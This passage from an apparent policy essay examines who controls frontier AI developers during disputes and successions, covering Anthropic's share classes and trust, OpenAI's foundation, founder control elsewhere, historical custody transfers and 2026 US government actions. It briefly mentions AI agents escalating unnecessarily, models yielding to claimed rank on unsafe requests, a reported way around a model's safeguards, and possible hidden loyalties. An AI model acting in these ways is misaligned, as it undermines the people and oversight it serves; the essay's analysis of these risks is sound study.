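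In a dispute, the right response will often be to refer the matter to someone else rather than obey or refuse. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests how well models choose between cooperating, refusing and escalating in 600 situations based on accident investigations, emergency records and similar reports. It words each request in four ways, one neutral and the others adding urgency, an appeal to authority or social pressure. Eight models, most of them small or fairly old, chose correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In about 16% of situations, a model's decision changed with the wording.

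When three specialist AI agents advised a final decision-maker, accuracy fell to about 55% and the share of cases that the system escalated unnecessarily rose from 4% to 28%. The specialists had been told to look for risks, which probably contributed to the unnecessary escalations. In the two-boards example, escalation would be useful only if the company had named someone both boards accepted, such as a judge.

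Claims of rank may also sway models. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that AI agents given a lower-status role complied more often with unsafe requests. Some of those requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke, so the result is weak evidence about coups. It may still matter here because both boards would claim to outrank the model.

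No published test seems to have given a model equally official-looking instructions from two rival boards, or checked whether a model becomes passive after someone steals its weights. A realistic test would give an AI agent working passwords, let both sides send genuine and forged documents, and run for days. It would also have to include the models that developers use internally, since insiders in a dispute would probably use those. Even a model that passed might have a secret loyalty that the test didn't trigger.

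## Succession rules in AI companies' charters

Claude's constitution gives the final say on safety to Anthropic's official decision-making processes. Who runs those processes depends on the company's charter, the legal document that sets out its shares and the rules for electing its board. A charter also determines who gets a founder's votes when the founder leaves or dies, sometimes in a share-conversion clause that few people read beforehand.

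### Votes, seats and special shares

In an ordinary company, each share usually carries one vote in the election of directors. Shareholders can't give the chief executive orders, so if they are unhappy, they have to elect different directors and wait for them to act. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, the board normally has to propose any change to the charter and the shareholders have to approve it.

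Special shares separate voting power from ownership. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and those 10 carry ten votes each and the other shares carry one each, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or 53%, and can elect the whole board. A charter can also attach a specific power to a share, such as the right to fill certain board seats.

### Anthropic's two controlling shares

Anthropic, which described its structure as "novel" in its October 2026 filing, has five classes of share. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares carry the same claim on profits but almost no votes, and their holders are mostly business partners. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon and Google, which hold Class N shares, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which let them vote on only a few matters.

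The other two classes consist of one share each, with no claim on profits. The Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. It lets the trustees elect four of the seven directors and generally remove those four. The Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, a company owned by seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, and selling more stock doesn't dilute that percentage.

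The founders vote among themselves on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority of them agrees, the LLC casts its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). For example, if Class A holders split 60 to 40, the LLC's votes do too, and the public's choice wins.

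This is a sensible rule for a deadlock, because the company always gets a decision. But founders who expect the public to agree with them have little reason to compromise.

Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave them with little influence under one vote per share. Wise objected that public shareholders have to trust that the founders are suitable, since shareholders' votes can't change the arrangement.

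The filing does make clear who counts as a founder. Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since it began, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but a footnote states that he has no part in directing the Class F share (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Without the footnote, a close vote could have led to a dispute over whether there were seven or eight founders.

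### When the founders leave

A founder can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", according to the Reuters report *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Ya Libnan, 2026). Suppose the founders leave one at a time and nobody replaces them.

| Founders left in the LLC | How many must agree | Who can replace the three general directors |
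|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Any four founders |
| 6 | 4 | Any four founders, or Class A holders if the founders split 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | Any three founders |
| 4 | 3 | Any three founders, or Class A holders if the founders split 2–2 |
| 3 | 2 | Any two founders |
| 2, for up to 90 days | 2 | Both founders, or Class A holders if they disagree |
| 1, for up to 90 days | 1 | That founder alone |
| Fewer than 3, after 90 days | None | Class A holders, a few seats at a time |

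If only three founders remained, two of them would control most of the general vote. Each founder had about 240 million Class A shares at the time of the filing, roughly 1.4% of the company, and Lichtenberg reports that founders can keep their say after giving away 98% of those shares. Two founders who had done so would together own about 0.06% of Anthropic.

This could last a long time. If each of the seven founders independently had a 5% chance of leaving each year, it would take about 22 years on average for five of them to leave. But the 5% is invented, and founders who left OpenAI together might well leave Anthropic together too. An accident that killed six of the founders would apparently give the survivor sole control of the Class F share for up to 90 days.

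The founders may also be able to delay the expiry of the Class F share. Dina reports that the filing lets them name confidential, ranked successors, and Reuters reports that the share starts to expire only when two or fewer founders "or their successors" remain. If successors can name their own successors, the share might never expire.

Keeping the names confidential reduces the crown-prince problem, and an heir to one seventh of a vote has little to gain from hastening the succession. Ranking the names helps if the first choice is dead or unwilling. But a secret list can't settle other people's expectations in advance, as primogeniture did. When a founder dies, somebody also has to produce the list and convince the other founders that it is the latest version.

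The "cause" clause gives whoever applies it some influence over which side has a majority among the founders. If six founders were split three against three, removing one for cause would give the other side control. A founder whom the board dismissed without cause might be able to stay in the LLC and so help choose three directors of the company despite no longer working there. That would resemble Nazarbayev's position in Kazakhstan after he gave up the presidency.

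A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, so the trust's four directors could do it at any stage, even if all seven founders objected. The founders could then replace only their own three directors. They could also threaten to leave, which worked for OpenAI's staff in 2023.

Once the Class F share is gone, the board divides into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only one group comes up for election each year. KSL noted that companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, and that most large American companies have dropped it in favor of electing every director each year. Delaware's default rule for such boards also prevents shareholders from removing a director early without cause. If each group contained one of the three general seats, an outsider who won every election would need three annual meetings to fill those seats, and would still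 face four directors chosen by the trust.

### Who can overrule the trustees

The trust would therefore become the most powerful body at Anthropic after the founders leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company then.

Zinner reports that Anthropic's trust has five trustee positions, one of them vacant when the company filed its final prospectus, and that the trustees fill them by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. Terms last one year, and trustees can renew them without limit. Any three trustees who agree could presumably, without breaking the rules, decline to renew the others, choose their replacements and so control four board seats. The same process could slowly change the trust's purpose.

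Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Both seem right to me, because trustees who share the founders' views will protect the mission as the founders understand it but may be slow to act against the founders.

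The trust has less control over one of its four seats, the "designated" seat. When the trust appoints a director to this seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. If the designated director sided with the founders' three directors, they would have a majority of four. This may be part of what Mowshowitz means by saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

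The check makes it harder for a few trustees to take over the company suddenly, but it also helps the people the trust is supposed to oversee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq's rules usually reserve that committee for independent directors, but KSL reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for companies with a controlling shareholder. Amodei therefore has a say in choosing the trust's directors, who could dismiss her.

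An empty seat can greatly weaken the trust's right to choose a majority of the board, even if no one challenges that right. One of the trust's four seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

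It is harder to tell who can rewrite the trust's powers. Under the charter that loops examined, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. That rule was in a separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote. To judge how secure the trustees are, outsiders would need to know how large that majority must be and who counts toward it.

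Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share ending up with someone who doesn't support its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. By Meng's test, this protection is fairly weak. Delaware law lets directors balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for failing to balance the two.

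### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

Public officials helped write OpenAI's rules. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, negotiated conditions before agreeing not to oppose the change.

Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26% of the business, but that OpenAI's agreement with California preserves the foundation's power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. A shareholder with 26% of ordinary votes couldn't do that. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases and require changes to safety procedures. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding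 on safety and security.

If OpenAI had a bad chief executive, the commercial board could dismiss him, and if it refused, the foundation could replace the board. But many of the same people sit on both boards, so they would be deciding whether to replace themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax-law scholar at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

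OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer. The two can't outvote the directors who sit on both boards, but they can warn the rest of the foundation's board about something the company's executives would rather not disclose.

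The directors of OpenAI's foundation choose one another, much as Anthropic's trustees do, and no shareholders elect them. In Fortune (2026), Fried criticized a similar arrangement at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could do great damage to its owner, Unilever, but "couldn't easily be removed". OpenAI's foundation does answer to attorneys general, who can take a charity's directors to court if they neglect its purpose. OpenAI also can't cancel its agreements with them on its own. But voters elect the attorneys general in both states, and a new one may care less about enforcing a predecessor's agreement.

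During a disputed succession, the safety committee could keep a caretaker or a usurper from releasing a dangerous model while others settled who was in charge, because its power to stop a release doesn't depend on who is chief executive. This is an inference, since the committee has not faced such a dispute. The committee wouldn't help if the dispute were over who sat on the foundation's board, because rival boards could each appoint a committee.

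### Founder control at SpaceX and Meta

SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, and Elon Musk runs both. Removing him reportedly takes a vote of SpaceX's Class B shares, and he reportedly holds about 91.6% of them, so in practice only he could remove himself. Reuters contrasted this with Anthropic, where the founders' votes are spread among seven people.

There is little doubt about who controls such a company while the founder is alive and well, but control after the founder's death depends on whether the special votes end too. Other technology companies have set opposite rules on this. Under the terms in Google's 2004 prospectus, a founder's high-vote shares would become ordinary shares on his death, although Larry Page and Sergey Brin could each leave their votes to the other for only nine months. Facebook, now Meta, told investors before its 2012 listing that if Mark Zuckerberg still controlled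 the company when he died, control might pass to a successor he had designated.

If SpaceX followed Google's approach, the current holders of the other 8.4% of the Class B shares would own the whole class. If the rule on removal still applied, they might be the only people who could remove Musk's successor. Under Meta's approach, Musk's 91.6% of the class could go to one heir or several. If three heirs divided it equally, each would have about 30.5%, and any two could outvote the third. If two heirs divided it equally and disagreed, the other Class B holders would have to break the tie. SpaceX's risk of a succession crisis therefore depends heavily on the conversion terms of its Class B shares.

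Zuckerberg can also keep his votes after giving up his job. In 2016, Facebook proposed ending his majority control some time after he left the company's leadership, as part of a plan to issue non-voting shares. It dropped the whole plan in 2017 after shareholders sued. Meta's charter, like Anthropic's, provides for staggered three-year board terms once the high-vote shares lose their majority, so shareholders would gain control of the board only gradually.

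Companies defend founder control as a way to pursue long-term plans without pressure from investors. Some evidence suggests that investors don't suffer for it at first. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies listed since 1980 with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of unusually promising companies can demand more votes, so the extra votes may reflect a company's promise rather than cause its success. Three years is also too short to show what happens when a founder declines or dies.

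Meta's recent history gives some support to Whitehead and Nash's worry about founders' voting power. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the issue. Reuters cited this as an example of a founder ignoring investors at a cost, but a board without a controlling founder might have resisted them too.

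### DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind has no charter that protects it from its owner, Alphabet. Its leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. The head of DeepMind reports to Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, whom Alphabet's board can dismiss. In 2025, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held slightly more than half of the votes that elect the board.

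This makes it easy to remove a bad head of DeepMind, since Pichai can do it without a vote of trustees or shareholders. But nobody at DeepMind has an independent right to object if Alphabet wants to use its models for a different purpose, and a dispute over who runs Alphabet would also become a dispute over who runs DeepMind. If one of Alphabet's two founders died, the other could control their combined votes for nine months at most. After that, only the surviving founder could hold a majority alone, and their own shares are unlikely to be enough.

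### How the rules compare

| Who has control | Is the next holder known? | Can anyone remove a bad holder? | Can the holder rewrite the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | Only through confidential lists | For cause, though it is unclear who decides | Not without the board |
| Anthropic's trustees | No, the trustees choose | Other trustees, at the yearly renewal; the founders and employees may be able to overrule them | Not alone |
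| OpenAI's foundation board | No, the directors choose | Fellow directors, or a court if the board neglects its purpose | Not the terms agreed with the attorneys general |
| Musk at SpaceX | Depends on what happens to his Class B shares | Only Musk | Largely, with directors he can elect |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | Possibly someone he has designated | Not while he keeps his majority | Largely, with directors he can elect |
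| The head of DeepMind | No, Pichai chooses | Pichai | No, Alphabet sets them |

None of these companies publicly names a successor. Anthropic and OpenAI name the people who will choose one, which may be enough if those people can meet quickly and the staff accept their decision, but not if the choosers are divided.

SpaceX and Meta are the most exposed to a bad founder, but it would be hard for anyone else to seize control of them lawfully. Anthropic and OpenAI have spread control among more people, which makes it less likely that one person can entrench themselves. It also creates more points to dispute, such as what counts as "cause" or whether a director's removal has to go to the employees.

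Some of these weaknesses would be easy to fix. Anthropic could publish the full trust agreement and set a deadline for filling vacant seats, after which a named outsider would fill them. The founders could leave their sealed lists with a law firm that works for none of them and can confirm which version is the latest. Trustees might appoint someone unsuitable to meet the deadline, and the law firm could leak the names. But both risks seem smaller than having seven founders' votes, or a majority of the board, in doubt when somebody dies.

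## Moving control from one institution to another

Pichai has authority over everyone at DeepMind, but if a company hands its AI system to a government, there may be nobody with authority over both who can settle a dispute.

Transfers between institutions are also harder because the new institution may lack the staff and skill to run the system. The institution giving up the system knows it better, and can use that knowledge to delay the transfer, keep copies or demand something in return.

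No government has taken over a frontier AI developer, so the evidence comes from other technologies. The United States moved its nuclear program from the Army to civilians in 1947, four countries divided the Soviet nuclear arsenal in the 1990s, and the US government gave up its oversight of internet naming in 2016.

### From the Army to a civilian commission

The US Army's Manhattan Engineer District, under General Leslie Groves, built the first atomic bombs. The war ended in August 1945, but Congress took almost a year to pass the Atomic Energy Act, which put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge.

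During that year Groves was a caretaker who didn't know who would succeed him. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, he first tried to change as little as possible. But scientists and technicians at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, were eager to return to civilian work, and DuPont was determined to stop running the Hanford site. Early in 1946 Groves began planning further ahead, although this might limit what a future commission could do. He extended most of the operating contracts to mid-1947 and turned to General Electric to replace DuPont.

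President Truman named the Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners in late October 1946. According to its *Initial Report of the Commission* (1947), they spent two weeks in November visiting the main sites and then worked out the details of the transfer in December, while the Army kept everything running. The program employed more than 5,000 people directly and over 50,000 more through contractors, so the commissioners had to arrange funding that would not lapse on the day of the transfer. They took over at midnight on December 31. The Army's district engineer, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, became their acting deputy general manager, and they told all the transferred staff to carry on as before.

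The Act had created the commission without transferring the assets, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes, so Truman transferred them by a separate order. *Executive Order 9816*, which the Truman Library reproduces in full, covers weapons, factories, patents, contracts, technical information and records. If the secretary of war wanted to keep certain records and the commission objected, the president would decide. Other agencies had to give the commission an inventory of any related property, and the budget director would settle disputes about the inventory's form. Military staff stayed on loan, and agencies that had been helping the Army had to give 30 days' notice before stopping.

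The commission reported that the transfer caused no interruption, though it was judging its own work after only four weeks. Most of the trouble was political. The Senate had not yet confirmed the commissioners when they took charge of the country's nuclear weapons, and Republicans had won control of Congress. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1969), the commission's official history, describes senators using the confirmation hearings to reopen the argument about the military's role. The Senate did not confirm the chairman, David Lilienthal, until April 1947.

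During the hearings, the War Department put Groves on the committee that monitored the commission for the military. Lilienthal had warned that this would probably cause problems, because Groves had previously run the whole project.

The stockpile the commission inherited probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. When the commission chose an industrial company to run the Oak Ridge laboratory, many scientists concluded that it knew little about managing research, and Hewlett and Duncan report that some talked of resigning. In 1951 Truman transferred some bombs to the Air Force. A history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, counts this among the most important decisions of the period because it ended the civilian commission's exclusive control.

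### The Soviet arsenal

On August 18, 1991, officials opposed to President Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms isolated him at his holiday home in Crimea and cut off his communications. This also disabled the briefcase he would have used to authorize a nuclear launch. The defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the chief of the general staff also had briefcases, and Yazov was one of the plotters. By some later accounts, the commanders of the air force, navy and rocket forces agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters. The coup collapsed after three days, so nobody found out whether they would have ignored one.

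Four months later the Soviet Union broke up. Gorbachev resigned on December 25 and gave his nuclear briefcase to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, the same evening. But thousands of warheads were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which were now independent. No government had authority over all four countries any longer, so the legal basis for the transfer was a series of agreements.

| Date | Step |
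|---|---|
| December 1991 | The four countries agree that Russia's president will decide on any use of the weapons, with the consent of the other three leaders |
| May 1992 | The last short-range weapons leave Ukraine; Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan promise to become non-nuclear states |
| July 1993 | Ukraine's parliament claims ownership of the weapons still on its soil |
| January 1994 | Ukraine agrees with Russia and the United States to give up its warheads in return for reactor fuel, aid and security assurances |
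| April 1995 | The last warheads leave Kazakhstan |
| June 1996 | The last warheads leave Ukraine |
| November 1996 | The last warheads leave Belarus |

Russia and Ukraine split custody for most of this time. Russia had the launch codes, but Ukraine had the missiles on its territory, and in 1992 it put the troops around them under its own administration. Ukraine probably couldn't have fired the missiles without Russia's help, though some experts thought its engineers could eventually have found a way around the codes. Russia couldn't remove the warheads without Ukraine's consent, and Ukraine used this to bargain for two years.

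The 1994 deal reduced the need for trust by dividing the exchange into stages. In the first ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 of its roughly 1,900 long-range warheads, and Russia would send fuel for Ukraine's power stations. If Russia had stopped sending fuel during this stage, Ukraine would have given up only about a tenth of those warheads.

A staged transfer could not protect a promise meant to last indefinitely. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain assured Ukraine that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, by which time Ukraine had no nuclear weapons left to withhold. People still argue about whether Ukraine could have kept them. An AI developer that gave a government its model weights in return for promises about their use would have a similar problem. The developer could at least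 go to court, but that would help only if the government obeyed the court.

Record-keeping failed as well. About 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium stayed behind in a warehouse in Kazakhstan, reportedly because Moscow had lost track of it. The United States bought it and flew it out in 1994.

### Internet naming

The US government's withdrawal from internet naming was much calmer. The Commerce Department had a contract with ICANN, which processed changes to the master list of internet domains such as .org. The department approved each change before the company Verisign published it. To give up this role, the government mainly had to let the contract expire.

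In March 2014 the department announced that it would do so if the people and organizations that used the naming system could produce a plan that met its conditions. The plan had to have broad support, keep the system secure and stable, meet the needs of the organizations that relied on it, and keep the internet open. The department also ruled out any plan that would put another government or an intergovernmental body in its place. Everyone therefore knew from the start what the plan had to achieve, and no rival state could hope to gain control through the process.

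The contract was due to end in September 2015, but the department extended it by a year because the plan wasn't ready. Much of the work was deciding who would keep ICANN in check after government oversight ended. Under ICANN's new bylaws, groups representing businesses, internet users and others can together reject its budget, remove individual directors or dismiss the whole board. ICANN and Verisign also ran the new process alongside the old one for three months and compared the results.

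Some members of Congress fought the transfer, and Congress barred the department from spending money on it. Four states sued days before the deadline, but a federal judge refused to intervene. The contract expired as planned at the end of September 2016, and ordinary users noticed no difference.

This transfer was easier than most would be because ICANN and Verisign already had custody of the system and the skill to run it, and the government wanted to give up its role.

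### Custody while authority was in doubt

| | US nuclear program | Soviet arsenal | Internet naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Five months from the Act | Just over five years from the coup attempt | Two and a half years from the announcement |
| Custody in the meantime | The Army | Split between Russia and the three other countries | ICANN and Verisign |
| Who could settle disputes | The president | Nobody, so the countries bargained | The Commerce Department and the courts |
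| Overlap | Seven weeks of joint preparation | Years of shared control without a settled plan | Three months of running both processes |
| Main failures | Departing staff and a late political fight | Lost material and broken assurances | A year's delay and a last-minute lawsuit |

Custody became a bargaining chip only in the Soviet case, where it was split. Three cases can't prove that the split was the cause, and the collapse of a state differs from the other two transfers in almost every way. But the cases suggest that the two sides should agree on who will keep custody before they argue about authority.

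The drawback of temporary custody is that the custodian can use its position to resist the transfer. The Army could have resisted handing over the nuclear program in 1946, but the president commanded the Army and appointed the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which was taking over. An AI company with custody of its own model and the government share no superior except the courts.

### What the US government did in 2026

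The US government intervened in frontier AI in three main ways in 2026, without taking over any company. The mildest was the June 2 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

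Formally, this gave the government only access. But The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and regular consultation, whether or not the law requires it. If so, some authority over releases has moved informally to the government. A company would find that hard to challenge because there is no official decision to appeal.

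#### The export-control order

Ten days later, the government issued the order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Anthropic trained a filter to block the method and then restored access in stages, with Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1. Perez adds that OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that the June 2 order did not say who may halt a model already in use.

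For about two and a half weeks, the government had the final say over who could use the two models, so it had taken over part of the company's authority without gaining custody of the weights.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair process set by law. This seems reasonable even if the officials were right about the danger. If an order has no stated legal basis, the staff who receive it can't easily tell whether the official had the power to give it.

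#### The supply-chain designation

The dispute with the Department of War had begun months earlier, over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop these limits. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and he chose the designation.

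On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company a fair process, and exceeded its powers under the law Hegseth cited.

According to Lin's order, once Anthropic had supplied a model for the department's systems, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" that copy or see what people asked it. Only contracts limited how the model could be used, and if the department had ignored them, Anthropic might never have found out. The department and its contractors therefore already had practical custody of their copies, and the dispute was about who had the authority to decide how to use them.

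Even with custody of the copies, the department depended on Anthropic. The copies could not improve by themselves, and the department would have needed Anthropic's staff to train a replacement.

The designation mainly ended access to Claude, without moving custody or giving the department the authority it wanted. Some agencies began blocking Claude the same day President Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, which could have done much more damage. Amazon and Google provide computing power to Anthropic and also sell services to the military, so Anthropic might have lost data centers it depends on. Lin blocked that order too.

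In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

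The courts applied different laws and emphasized different aspects of control. Lin stressed that Anthropic couldn't reach the deployed copies, while the appeals court considered how the model might behave. Both concerns matter in a transfer, because an institution with complete custody of a model still depends on how somebody else trained it.

Lin's ruling remained in effect after that decision, and the appeals court case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

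| Intervention | Authority | Custody | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | No formal change | No change | The government can see models early if developers agree |
| Export-control order | The government decided who could use two models | No change | All customers lost access until Anthropic restored it in stages |
| Supply-chain designation | The department failed to gain authority over how it could use Claude | No change, since the department already had copies | Many agencies stopped using Claude |

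### The case for a government takeover

Nationalization means a government takes ownership of a company. The Cairo Review places this at the far end of a range of government control and expects the United States to move along that range in stages. The government would first require reports and tests, then require its approval for some releases, and then bring developers into classified work with priority access to chips and power. It would consider a full takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. Likely triggers include a model with obviously dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, heavy military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough.

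Supporters of stronger government control argue that elected leaders should make decisions about national defense. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier limits lawful military uses. Thayer was defending the designation, not nationalization. His argument would be stronger if only one or two companies could build the models the military needed, because the military couldn't buy from someone else.

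The Cairo Review adds that a developer that considers its own model too dangerous for general release has already accepted the main premise of state control. A government could also act as a higher authority for companies that lack one, for example by appointing a caretaker if two boards were fighting over a company. Voters can remove a government, whereas nobody can remove the founder of a company like SpaceX against his will.

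### The case against

The most immediate problem is that the new institution may lack the skill to run the system. Although the Atomic Energy Commission kept most of the Army's organization, its scientists doubted its competence. AI researchers can easily find other jobs, and a government can't force them to stay. The Cairo Review predicts that even China, where the state has far more power over companies, will steer its AI developers instead of seizing them, because a nationalized laboratory could fall behind if it lost its best researchers.

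American law is another obstacle, because a takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution that courts could not settle quickly. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not authorized the seizure, and the owners got their mills back. An AI company that won a similar case might get its offices and data centers back, but the government could have copied the weights in the meantime.

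A takeover would also give control of the AI to an institution that already commands the army and the police. Because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse the Department of War's terms in 2026 and sue. The government could dismiss the head of a nationalized laboratory for refusing such terms.

The argument for letting a government stop a release therefore seems stronger than the argument for letting it run the model, though this is an inference from a handful of cases. Stopping a release takes less skill, is easier to reverse and leaves custody of the model with somebody else. Officials could abuse this power by punishing a critic or helping a competitor, but a law could reduce that risk by requiring written reasons, an expiry date and a fast appeal for each order.

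### When the government itself changes hands

If a government nationalized an AI system, control of the system would pass to each new government. American presidents can reverse much of their predecessors' policy on their first day. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it hours after taking office in January 2025. A new president could give a nationalized AI system new instructions just as quickly.

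Government ownership could also make losing an election more frightening. In the earlier example, a governing party had a 0.45 chance of returning to power if it left office peacefully and a 0.3 chance of keeping power by force, so it left. If control of the leading AI system raised its chance of keeping power by force to 0.5, the party would do better to fight. It would have even more reason to fight if it expected the winners to use the system against it. The numbers are invented, but the problem would exist under any government that might use the system to stay in power.

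Timing also matters because a new administration may oppose the transfer. The Commerce Department gave up its role in internet naming less than four months before Trump, whose campaign had opposed the move, took office. If the department had extended the contract for another year, his administration could have canceled the transfer. A government takeover of an AI company that began late in a president's term might lose its backers after the company's managers had left but before the government had chosen replacements.

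An independent commission might provide more continuity. The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* allowed the president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and later commissioners were to serve staggered terms. A new president would have needed years to replace most of them. The Supreme Court has since narrowed Congress's power to protect officials in this way, so members of a similar commission might be easier to remove today. If the protection did hold, voters would find it harder to get rid of bad commissioners.

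### Europe's duty to help a successor

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties on an AI system's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under Article 25, the provider role transfers to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, or substantially modifies it. The role also transfers if the other company gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

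The first provider is then no longer the legal provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. It has to supply the necessary information, along with the technical access and other help that the new provider needs to comply with the Act and can reasonably expect. Suppose a bank turns a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets a loan. The bank becomes the provider and has to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements, which it may be unable to do without the original developer's test results and technical documents.

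When control moves between institutions, the old holder may keep knowledge that the new one needs. The Act addresses this by requiring the first provider to share that knowledge. But the first provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The Act also protects trade secrets and intellectual property, so the new provider has no general right to the weights.

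The duty would rarely apply to the transfers that matter most here. If a company were acquired but kept selling the same system under the same name, it would remain the legal provider and the duty would not apply. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which are the most likely reasons for a government takeover. The duty is new even for ordinary products. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

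Lawmakers could write a broader version that requires each frontier developer to keep an up-to-date handover file and to pay key staff to stay for several months after a transfer, much as Army officers stayed on loan to the Atomic Energy Commission. Staff could still refuse to stay. A file that explained how to run the whole system would also be very valuable to a thief, so the company would have to protect it as carefully as the model weights.

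## Gradual drift and permanent entrenchment

A lawful, orderly transfer can still lead to an AI system being used in ways its founders would have rejected. It can also give control to someone nobody will ever be able to remove. Rules that prevent one of these outcomes often make the other more likely.

### How small changes add up

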